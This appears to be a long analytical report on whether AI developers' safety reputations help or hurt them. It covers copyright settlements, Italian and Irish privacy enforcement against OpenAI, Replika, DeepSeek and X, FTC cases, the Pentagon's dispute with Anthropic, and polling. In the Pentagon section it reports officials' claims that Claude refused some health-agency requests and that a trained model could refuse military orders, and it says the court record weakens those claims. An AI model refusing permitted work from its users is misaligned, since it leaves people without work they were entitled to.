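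Legal differences between the two cases are enough to explain why the company with the stronger safety reputation did much worse. Alsup allowed three authors to sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position, so his case covered the owners of nearly half a million works. Chhabria's decision bound only the thirteen authors in front of him. The two judges also disagreed about how to treat the downloading. Neither had to consider what the companies had said about safety.

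If another developer settled a class action over the same pirate library, comparing its payment per work with Anthropic's $3,000 would be more informative. The comparison would still be imperfect, because every later plaintiff can now start from Anthropic's figure, and a company's finances affect how hard it bargains.

### Customers and partners

In 2026 the complaints came from people closer to Anthropic. Mint described a growing backlash in Silicon Valley against a company "long seen as the responsible AI company". Critics objected that Claude Design competes directly with partners such as the design software maker Figma, that Anthropic kept customer data for 30 days, and that its Fable 5 model at first had safeguards users did not know about. Some called Anthropic's warnings about open-source AI self-serving.

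Mint frames the whole story around the company's safety reputation, but its account is only a few sentences long, names no critic and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of how widespread the complaints were. Mint says customers are moving to cheaper open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) as trust erodes, though the lower price alone might explain the move.

The complaints differ in how well they match Anthropic's claims:

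- Competing with a partner contradicts nothing in a safety framework. Figma may reasonably feel let down, but large software companies often build products that rival those of their customers.
- Keeping data for 30 days sets one kind of care against another, because a developer that wants to catch misuse has a reason to keep records of it. Anthropic's September launch of a monitoring service without such retention suggests that the objection had commercial weight.
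- The undisclosed safeguards come closest to hypocrisy, because Anthropic presents itself as open about how its models work. A customer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is incapable or a hidden rule is holding it back. The safeguards may well have served safety, so the broken claim concerns openness.
- The charge about open-source AI goes to motive. If people believe that Anthropic issues warnings to hold back its competitors, the warnings earn it no goodwill.

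The stakeholder study implies that a reputation for a safe product should make little difference to the complaints about data and hidden safeguards, since customers were those affected. Mint's opening words suggest instead that the reputation led to disappointment. Neither is decisive, because a journalist may mention a reputation only to make a story interesting, and Mint's article doesn't show how customers would have reacted to the same policy at Google or Meta.

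### OpenAI's voice and exit agreements

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new voice mode for ChatGPT. Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the film *Her*, said that one of the voices sounded like her and that she had declined Altman's request to provide one. OpenAI denied copying her and said another actress had recorded the voice, but stopped offering it. TechTarget's *AI companies losing public trust in safety* reported that the *Washington Post* later found records supporting the denial.

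The Johansson dispute was about consent and had no direct connection with safety, yet TechTarget included it in an article about trust in AI safety. This was probably because Jan Leike had just left OpenAI, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the company had then disbanded his team. In the same article, a consultant said of the industry in general that "AI ethics-washing is rampant". The article also cites a poll of 3,000 American adults in which 55% believed AI companies weren't considering ethics. TechTarget said that recent missteps had reinforced this view, but the poll dates from the previous November, about six months before the dispute.

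A second dispute that month is a much better example of hypocrisy. Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within days the company told former employees it would not enforce the terms. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. In July, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting problems to regulators.

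This case fits the false signal better than a broken promise in the narrow sense, because no OpenAI safety policy had promised to let former staff speak. Outsiders could reasonably take former employees' silence as a sign that they had no serious worries, while the company was making it expensive for them to speak. Those employees were also among the few people able to check what OpenAI said about safety. An ordinary software company with the same contracts would have treated its staff badly without misleading the public about a danger.

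Anthropic had used similar but milder terms. In July 2024 one of its co-founders acknowledged on an online forum that the company had routinely included non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. He said that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company was removing the clauses and would not enforce existing ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. The episode drew far less attention than OpenAI's.

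This could be leniency toward the developer with the stronger safety reputation, but Anthropic's terms were also less harsh. The company said it had never tied the clauses to shares that employees had already earned. It also admitted to using them two months after OpenAI did, when such clauses were no longer news, and far fewer people had heard of Anthropic.

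## Whether privacy and consumer regulators treat safety-branded developers differently

Privacy and consumer regulators usually have to publish reasons for their decisions, so readers can check whether a developer's good reputation helped it. The law leaves little room for reputation to help. European authorities are not required to weigh it when they set a fine, and in the United States a claim to be careful can itself break the law if it misleads people.

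### What the law lets regulators consider

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) governs how organisations handle information about identifiable people. It applies to a chatbot developer that trains a model on text about real people or stores its users' conversations. Article 83(2) lists eleven factors for deciding whether to fine a company and how much. For example, authorities must consider how serious the violation was, how many people it affected, whether it was careless or deliberate, and what the company did to repair the damage. They must also consider how well the company cooperated, whether it had broken the rules before, and how they learned of the violation.

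Two of the factors come close to reputation. One gives a company credit for following an approved code of conduct or certification scheme, which is a kind of reputation that somebody else has checked. The other, the last on the list, is "any other aggravating or mitigating factor" (as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal), and an authority could in principle count a record of care there. Guidelines from the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, add that setting a fine is not a mathematical exercise and that the result can be any amount up to the legal maximum. But under the guidelines, past breaches can raise a fine while a clean record doesn't lower it, because obeying the law is the least that a company should do. Under these rules, goodwill should affect a European fine only through conduct, such as quick repairs or unusual helpfulness.

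American consumer law can expose developers to legal liability for their safety claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company didn't intend to. The FTC presumes that safety claims matter to customers, and it expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before making them. A developer that advertises its chatbot as safe therefore takes on a legal burden that it would not take on by advertising the chatbot as funny.

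A company's vague praise of itself usually isn't legally deceptive, because reasonable customers don't treat it as fact. OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity is probably too vague to be deceptive by itself, but an age rating is specific enough to be. The risk also depends on who sues. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Many state laws allow penalties from the first violation, so the state suits against OpenAI are a more immediate financial threat than an FTC case would be.

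### American cases over AI claims

In the clearest completed cases, officials challenged specific claims by little-known companies. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its AI made severe errors less than once in 100,000 outputs. That November the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners to schools and stadiums, of exaggerating how well they detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. A week later the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. None of the three companies paid a fine.

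In a narrow sense, the law penalized hypocrisy in these cases, since the FTC would have had no deception case if the same scanner had been sold without the claim. The cases offer no evidence that officials punish a company more for having a general reputation for care. The states' suits against OpenAI could test whether they do, because the suits cite its general mission as well as specific claims.

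### Replika and ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, offers a better comparison. Between 2023 and 2025, it took action against three chatbot companies with different public images, and the same four board members adopted the main decision in each case.

The earliest case concerned Replika, a companion chatbot that the San Francisco company Luka presented as able to calm anxiety and improve users' mood. A user could set it up as a friend, a therapist, a romantic partner or a mentor. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the regulator opened the case on its own initiative after press reports. The authority found that Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender but not their age, and had no way to block people who said they were children. On February 2, 2023, it ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people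 in Italy.

Eight weeks later the Garante gave OpenAI the same kind of order, again acting on press reports. On March 20 a bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and it may also have exposed names, email addresses and parts of payment card details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI didn't properly tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on that data, and didn't check ages although its terms excluded children under 13.

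The Garante agreed to suspend OpenAI's ban after 12 days, compared with 140 days for Luka's. As conditions of suspension, both companies had to improve their privacy notices, ask users' ages, plan stronger age checks and make it easier for people to exercise their rights over their data. OpenAI also had to run a public information campaign. Of the regulatory decisions examined here, the faster suspension for OpenAI looks most like leniency toward a developer with a stronger safety reputation.

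There are other explanations, though. ChatGPT was new and hugely popular, and Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, publicly called the ban on it disproportionate. Replika was also riskier for children because it could hold sexual conversations. Luka told the Garante in March that it had blocked Italian users and was strengthening its age checks, and it asked twice that spring for the Replika ban to end. But it did not promise to stop offering sexual conversations in Italy until June 14, and the Garante suspended the ban eight days later. That timing suggests the delay had more to do with the product than with Luka's reputation.

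### How the Garante set the fines

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. OpenAI had defended itself by pointing to the kind of organisation it said it was, a small non-profit research company with limited resources that had never planned to run a large consumer service. The Garante rejected this defence in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), reasoning that a company has to follow the law before it starts handling people's data, however successful the service turns out to be, and that a lack of resources doesn't excuse a breach.

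At a hearing, OpenAI said that from the beginning it had used a privacy model based on transparency, privacy by design and letting users opt out. The Garante took this as proof that OpenAI knew its duties and had therefore been negligent, and it rated the negligence as serious. The Raine family's lawyers used OpenAI's safety publications against it in a similar way. But OpenAI made the statement at the hearing in its own defence, so the Garante's decision doesn't show that the company's public branding increased the fine.

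Conduct did affect the amount. The fine had three parts:

- €9 million for the linked failures over transparency, the legal basis for training and age checks. OpenAI's later improvements counted in its favour.
- €320,000 for failing to report the March bug to the Garante. The authority considered this minor, because the bug might have affected only 440 Italian users, OpenAI had fixed it quickly, and the company had reported it, though to the wrong authority.
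- €5.68 million for mishandling the information campaign. OpenAI had given a newspaper interview and paid for notices in two papers without first agreeing on the content with the Garante, as its order required.

About 38% of the fine was for how OpenAI responded to the regulator's order. Its reputation for care did not protect it from this charge, and a developer without that reputation could have avoided the charge by having its notices approved.

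Luka's €5 million fine ranks 74th of the 3,051 GDPR penalties listed in the Enforcement Tracker database. The Garante's *AI* (2025) also announced a new inquiry into how Luka had trained its model. The difference between the two fines is weak evidence of leniency. The regulation ties the maximum fine for a large company to its worldwide revenue, and OpenAI's fine was about 1.58% of its 2023 revenue of roughly €948 million. The Garante has removed its reasoning on the size of Luka's fine from the published decision while Luka's appeal is pending. Luka had also filed no defence to the formal charges, so it had given the authority nothing to weigh in its favour.

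### Why the court annulled OpenAI's fine

On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the whole decision against OpenAI because of where the company was established. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an EU office deals mainly with that country's data protection authority when its data processing affects people in several countries. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. It created an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised it in February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante formally charged OpenAI.

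The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were already complete by then, and it sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a case still open moves to the lead authority once the company has a main office in the EU. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. After ruling on this point, the judge did not examine OpenAI's nine other arguments, including its denials of the violations.

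The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published before the court released its reasoning, said the ruling had overturned the substance of the decision, but the court never ruled on the substance. The article also described the Garante's findings as hard to contest on the merits and said that it was then waiting for the court's reasons before considering an appeal.

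OpenAI therefore escaped the fine through a company structure that any developer can set up, whatever the developer says about safety. Luka made a similar argument, telling the Garante that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands. The Garante decided the case anyway, and EDPB's *AI* lists it as a national one.

### DeepSeek and cooperation

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, was banned fastest and cooperated least. On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked it what data it collected and whether it kept the data in China. DeepSeek answered that it had never entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to EU law. On January 30, the authority found that people in Italy could still use the website and ordered the company to stop processing their data, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). It also found that DeepSeek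 had committed several violations, including failing to cooperate and having no representative in the EU, but the order carried no fine. The Garante's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called DeepSeek's answer completely insufficient.

When South Korea's privacy regulator raised similar concerns a few weeks later, DeepSeek was more cooperative. It admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law, appointed a local representative, and suspended new downloads of its app from February 15 to April 28. Because the company and its reputation were the same in both countries, the comparison suggests that cooperation matters. However, the two countries' laws differ, and their governments' attitudes toward China may differ too.

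Two Irish cases suggest the same conclusion. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts after Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked it to. It changed its notices, made it easier for people to object, and began training in May 2025. X had started using posts to train Grok without waiting for the commission, which took it to court in August 2024. X then agreed to stop using some of the data. The commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that it also opened a formal inquiry into X's AI training in 2025. Meta has somewhat stronger safety branding than xAI, but its willingness to consult the regulator first explains the difference in treatment more directly.

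### The cases side by side

The table rates each company's safety branding because nobody knows what the regulators privately thought of the companies. Japan's and South Korea's early responses to ChatGPT were much milder than Italy's. Japan's privacy regulator warned OpenAI about collecting sensitive personal data without consent, and South Korea's fined OpenAI for not reporting the March 2023 bug in time.

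| Provider and country | Safety branding | Main issue | Speed | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Italy | Strong | Training data, privacy notices, age checks | Ban 10 days after the bug; fine 19 months after the ban | Ban, then €15 million fine | Ban suspended after 12 days; fine annulled |
| Luka (Replika), Italy | Weak | Privacy notices, no age checks | Fine 26 months after the ban | Ban, then €5 million fine | Ban suspended after 140 days; appeal pending |
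| DeepSeek, Italy | Weak | Denied that EU law applied | Ban 2 days after first request | Ban | No fine in that order; inquiry opened |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Weak | Data sent abroad | About a month after its global surge in popularity | Pause in new downloads | Downloads resumed after ten weeks |
| OpenAI, South Korea | Strong | Late report of the bug | About four months | Fine of 3.6 million won (under $3,000) | Regulator also recommended improvements |
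| OpenAI, Japan | Strong | Sensitive data | About six months after launch | Warning | No penalty with the warning |
| Meta, Ireland | Moderate | Training on public posts | Before training began | Pause at regulator's request | Training began in May 2025 |
| X (Grok), Ireland | Weak | Training on public posts | Court action within about three months | Court action, then formal inquiry | X gave up some data; inquiry opened in April 2025 |

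Only OpenAI has strong safety branding, so an apparent effect of safety reputation could be specific to OpenAI. There are also very few fines. The Cross-Border Data Forum counted one final action against generative AI in Europe up to March 2026, but it missed the Garante's fine against Luka. One of these two fines has been annulled and the other is under appeal.

### Rival explanations

ChatGPT drew attention partly because of its size. The Garante noted that it had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and that OpenAI might have trained its models on information about almost the entire population. DeepSeek had millions of downloads within days. But the Garante banned Replika before it banned ChatGPT, so a regulator may also act against a less popular chatbot.

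Concerns about children were central to the Replika decision and a significant part of the ChatGPT one, but the DeepSeek order did not rely on them. The Replika case also shows that an adults-only rule achieves little by itself. Because Luka's terms excluded minors, the Garante dropped a charge about children's consent, but it still held Luka responsible for failing to keep children out. When it checked again in 2025, it found that users who had registered with a false date of birth could later enter their real age and keep using the service.

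Complaints seem to matter less than press coverage in starting investigations. The Garante opened its Replika and ChatGPT cases after press coverage, although Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation of OpenAI in April 2023 after a complaint. Complaint numbers are also becoming a worse measure of harm. Ireland's commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and said that people had used AI to make many of the complaints. If press coverage starts investigations, a famous developer will face more of them, and safety branding could add to the number by making the developer more newsworthy.

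Where a company is established determines which regulators can act against it and how quickly. OpenAI dealt with separate authorities across Europe until February 2024, and mainly with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) afterwards. The DPC announced three new inquiries in 2025, covering X's AI training, TikTok's transfers of data to China and the security of records at a children's hospital. The lack of a new inquiry into OpenAI doesn't prove that the DPC had dropped the matter, because an authority can also supervise a company without announcing an inquiry.

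### Anthropic's shorter list

None of the decisions in the table concerns Claude, whose developer has the strongest safety branding. This is not evidence of leniency, because there is no comparable data-protection case over Claude.

Timing alone could explain much of the gap. Anthropic opened Claude to consumers in the European Union in May 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's launch and more than a year after Italy banned Replika and ChatGPT. By then the Garante had published what it expected of a chatbot's privacy notice, legal basis and age checks. Any national authority could also act against OpenAI for a time, but Anthropic avoided this because it had an Irish subsidiary to deal with European users.

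A further reason is that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses. When a company builds Claude into its own service, European law usually treats that company as responsible for the personal data and Anthropic as its supplier, so a person with a complaint would normally go to the company first. Anthropic also long avoided one of the main disputes by not training on consumers' conversations by default. It changed that policy in August 2025, and since then it has trained on the chats of consumers who don't opt out.

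American officials haven't consistently left Anthropic out either. The state attorneys general's warning of December 2025 and the federal inquiry of 2026 both included it, but the FTC's companion-chatbot orders did not. There are few cases to go on, and Anthropic's focus on business customers, later launch in Europe and minimum age of 18 explain its record at least as well as goodwill does.

Ireland could provide a fairer test, because its Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and X. If people complained there about Anthropic training on their Claude chats, the commission would be applying the same law to a practice similar to that of Anthropic's competitors. The comparison would have to account for how early each company consulted the commission, which seems to have mattered more than branding for Meta and X.

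## Political reception in the United States and Europe

Regulators have to justify their decisions under written rules, but politicians are freer to reward or punish a company for what it says about itself. Anthropic's safety claims have won it allies in American politics and made it enemies in the Trump administration, which wants AI to develop quickly with little regulation.

### The charge of fear-mongering

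In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay warning that developers were growing powerful systems they did not fully understand. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was accusing the company of frightening legislators into writing rules in its favour, which large developers could afford to obey and start-ups could not.

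If Sacks was right, Anthropic's warnings deserve no goodwill. But Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2025), judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides really disagree about the technology. Sacks saw gradual progress and healthy competition, while Clark thought AI might learn to improve itself and then advance much faster. Albergotti also noted that Sacks's theory was convenient for Anthropic's competitors.

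A week after the attack, Amodei responded in a statement that Anthropic agreed with the administration on most AI policy, and that the California safety law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. The exemption addresses the complaint about start-ups, but Anthropic could still profit from warning about AI's dangers, even if its fears are sincere.

People who share Anthropic's fears also criticized it. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepted that its staff were worried but called its mission hypocritical. Sacks thought the company exaggerated the danger, but Shapira argued that it played the danger down by building AI itself, which made it seem acceptable for anybody to do so.

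### Anthropic's refusal

The government was still a major Anthropic customer. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

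In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous killing. Amodei argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. The company also tied its refusal to its safety identity, saying that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

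On February 24, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but gave him three days to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

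Amodei refused publicly two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He opened with patriotism rather than safety, saying that Anthropic had been the first leading developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. He was addressing people who might see caution as weakness.

On February 27 President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He accused Anthropic of "duplicity" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and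 said its real aim was a veto over military operations.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of falsely signaling virtue, but the company had kept the limits it announced and lost business because it would not break that promise. Strictly speaking, then, it was not penalized for hypocrisy.

Help Net Security's opinion article *Does Anthropic deserve the trust of the cybersecurity community?* made a better-founded charge of inconsistency. Anthropic had loosened its safety framework two days before Amodei's statement, and the article argued that the fight with the Pentagon overshadowed the change. Its writer still thought Anthropic deserved trust for the moment and agreed with the company's case against the government.

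### The government's reasons

The administration mainly objected to a supplier deciding what the armed forces may do. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine this, "not unelected tech executives". On this view, even a sensible restriction is unacceptable if a supplier uses it to limit conduct that the law allows.

Pentagon officials also called the restrictions unnecessary, arguing that laws and military policies already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by the radio station WFMD, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. That makes its refusal to put both limits in a contract harder to explain. One possible explanation is that the two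 sides might disagree about whether a particular operation crossed a line, and the military did not want to settle that with a vendor during a war.

The third reason was reliability. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a memo on March 2 that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. He later gave three examples of the problem:

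- Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency.
- In a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the limits.
- An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

The court record weakens these examples. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Amodei had confirmed that he did not object to the operation. Anthropic also gave evidence that it cannot change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot see what the military asks the model. The government didn't rebut this evidence.

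A stronger form of the argument is that a developer shapes a model's behaviour in training, so the Pentagon could receive a model that refuses an order even if nobody at Anthropic intervenes remotely. As part of its branding, Anthropic tells the public that it trains Claude to hold to certain values, which can reassure parents but also makes this worry more plausible to military officials.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the most measured case for the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that courts should review national security decisions and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argued that the military can't base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. In the later appeal, the institute also cited Anthropic's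 statements about the dangers of advanced AI, as Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

### Two courts

The Pentagon had applied the supply chain label under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

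| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
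| Effect in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the first designation and the related orders | Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

Even the appeals court's majority did not dispute Lin's conclusion that Anthropic had no bad motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary. The majority held that the second law did not require a bad motive, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear losing lives if a model refused to cooperate in combat. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malicious intent.

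The disagreement that matters most for the question of reputation is over why officials punished Anthropic. If they did so because it spoke publicly about AI safety, its safety branding caused the backlash. If they did so because it refused a contract term, a company with no safety branding could have met the same response.

Lin relied largely on timing. The two limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. In his memo, Michael also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Lin thought nobody would write this to a company they believed might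 sabotage the military.

The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the Pentagon acted only after the refusal. It said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without public comment. The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that the designation was unrelated to the company's advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

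Both sides may be partly right. Anthropic had not lost its government work over safety branding before, so branding alone did not cause the break. But a company that refuses a customer's terms ordinarily loses only that customer's contract, while the February orders applied to every federal agency and every military contractor. The public quarrel probably explains much of that difference. A developer that refused the same terms quietly would make a good comparison, but OpenAI and xAI both accepted them.

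The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives this one a better chance than most because one judge dissented and the two courts disagree. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing and points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

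### Allies, customers and the cost

The refusal that offended Hegseth also won Anthropic support from very different groups. Seventeen former national security officials who had served under both parties asked the full court to reconsider the ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" leads to a supply chain label. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reported that Catholic theologians had told the court Anthropic's position conformed with their church's teaching. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, also filed a brief supporting it.

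Consumers responded quickly too. On February 28, the day after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. The data firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before.

These figures are rare evidence of people acting on an AI developer's reputation, but they don't show how many left ChatGPT for good. A one-day jump can look large because few people delete an app on a normal day. Claude's Super Bowl advertisements had raised its profile earlier that month, and many of those who deleted ChatGPT may have been angrier with OpenAI than impressed by Anthropic.

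More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or doubt about the label, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. Amodei (2026) wrote publicly in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. Both statements can be true, because the court estimate assumed that every measure would stay in force, while Amodei was describing the effect of the narrower letter that Anthropic had received in March. But the company also had a reason to stress the damage to a judge and play it down to customers.

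The government never fully stopped dealing with Anthropic. In April, Amodei met senior White House officials about Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and the National Security Agency began using it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war. Officials who needed the company's models evidently tolerated its principles, at least for a time.

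Michael had not changed his position by November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, when he told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk because it forbade the use of Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. The limits he described are broader than the two Lin found in the negotiations.

### The export order

The Commerce Department's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, later lifted, is harder to connect with Anthropic's reputation. OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, then faced similar restrictions on one of its models, though officials who resented Anthropic might still have welcomed a reason to act against it. The simplest explanation for both cases is that the government worried about what the models could do. Lifting the restrictions also suggests that the administration was not trying to shut Anthropic out permanently.

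### Why Republicans and Democrats agreed about Anthropic

Although the president calls Anthropic "radical left," Republicans' and Democrats' scores for the company differed by only one point in the 2026 Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in America. Anthropic came 15th overall and OpenAI 68th. Axios reported that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026.

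Part of the explanation is that the Harris Poll collected the ratings between February 13 and March 3, so 14 of the 19 days came before Trump's order. The dispute was already in the news during those 14 days, but few people would have heard the president attack the company. The poll is therefore a poor measure of how Republicans reacted to the order.

The raters were also unrepresentative of the country, because people scored only companies they said they knew at least somewhat. In Anthropic's case, that excluded about half the country, and Republicans more often than Democrats. The Republicans who did know Anthropic may have followed technology or used Claude at work, and they may have cared more about the product than about the president's opinion.

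About 325 people rated each company. If 110 were Republicans and 110 were Democrats, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the standard error of a party gap would be nearly 3 points. A real gap of 5 points for Anthropic could therefore appear as 1. OpenAI's 12-point gap is too large to attribute to sampling error.

The small gap may also hide an effect of the quarrel. Democrats have become more suspicious of AI companies, over jobs and the concentration of wealth, while Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured Republicans. Other AI companies' reputations "shifted to the right", as John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, put it, but Anthropic's did not. If Anthropic would otherwise have had a gap like OpenAI's, its public opposition to the administration could have made it relatively more attractive to Democrats, less attractive to Republicans, or both.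 Nobody can check this against earlier scores, because Anthropic was new to the poll in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026).

Another possibility is that Anthropic chose limits that people in both parties like. Many Americans on both the right and the left distrust government surveillance. People of both parties praised the refusal in Slingshot's interviews, which took place after Trump's order. Those interviews are better evidence of how people viewed the refusal than the Axios Harris scores, though the interviewer may have left out the government's side when describing it. Repeating the Axios Harris ratings in early 2027 would show whether the gap grew after Republicans had heard the president's view.

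### Europe

In Europe, officials have mostly treated Anthropic as one large American developer among several. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers that sign it a recognised way to show that they follow the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

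The Commission said that it would focus on whether signatories followed the code, and that non-signatories could expect more requests for information. Developers earn this form of leniency by signing, so Anthropic gets no more of it than OpenAI, which also signed.

The British government has been similarly even-handed. It signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. In January 2026 it announced that Anthropic would help build an AI assistant for its public website, starting with advice for job seekers. One project isn't enough to tell whether the company's safety reputation won it the job, since price and model quality also matter.

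The European Parliament's archive service uses Claude to help people search millions of historical documents. But in February 2026 the Parliament switched off built-in AI features on lawmakers' work devices, regardless of the developers' safety records, because it could not guarantee the security of data that those features sent to outside companies.

Much of Europe's political concern is about dependence on American technology, whichever company makes it. In January 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for more European control over digital infrastructure. The same month, France said its civil servants would replace American video-call services with a state-built one, and its armed forces reached an agreement to use models from Mistral, a French AI developer. These decisions were based partly on where a supplier is located, which testing can't change. They don't measure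 opinion of Anthropic, and most concern software other than chatbots.

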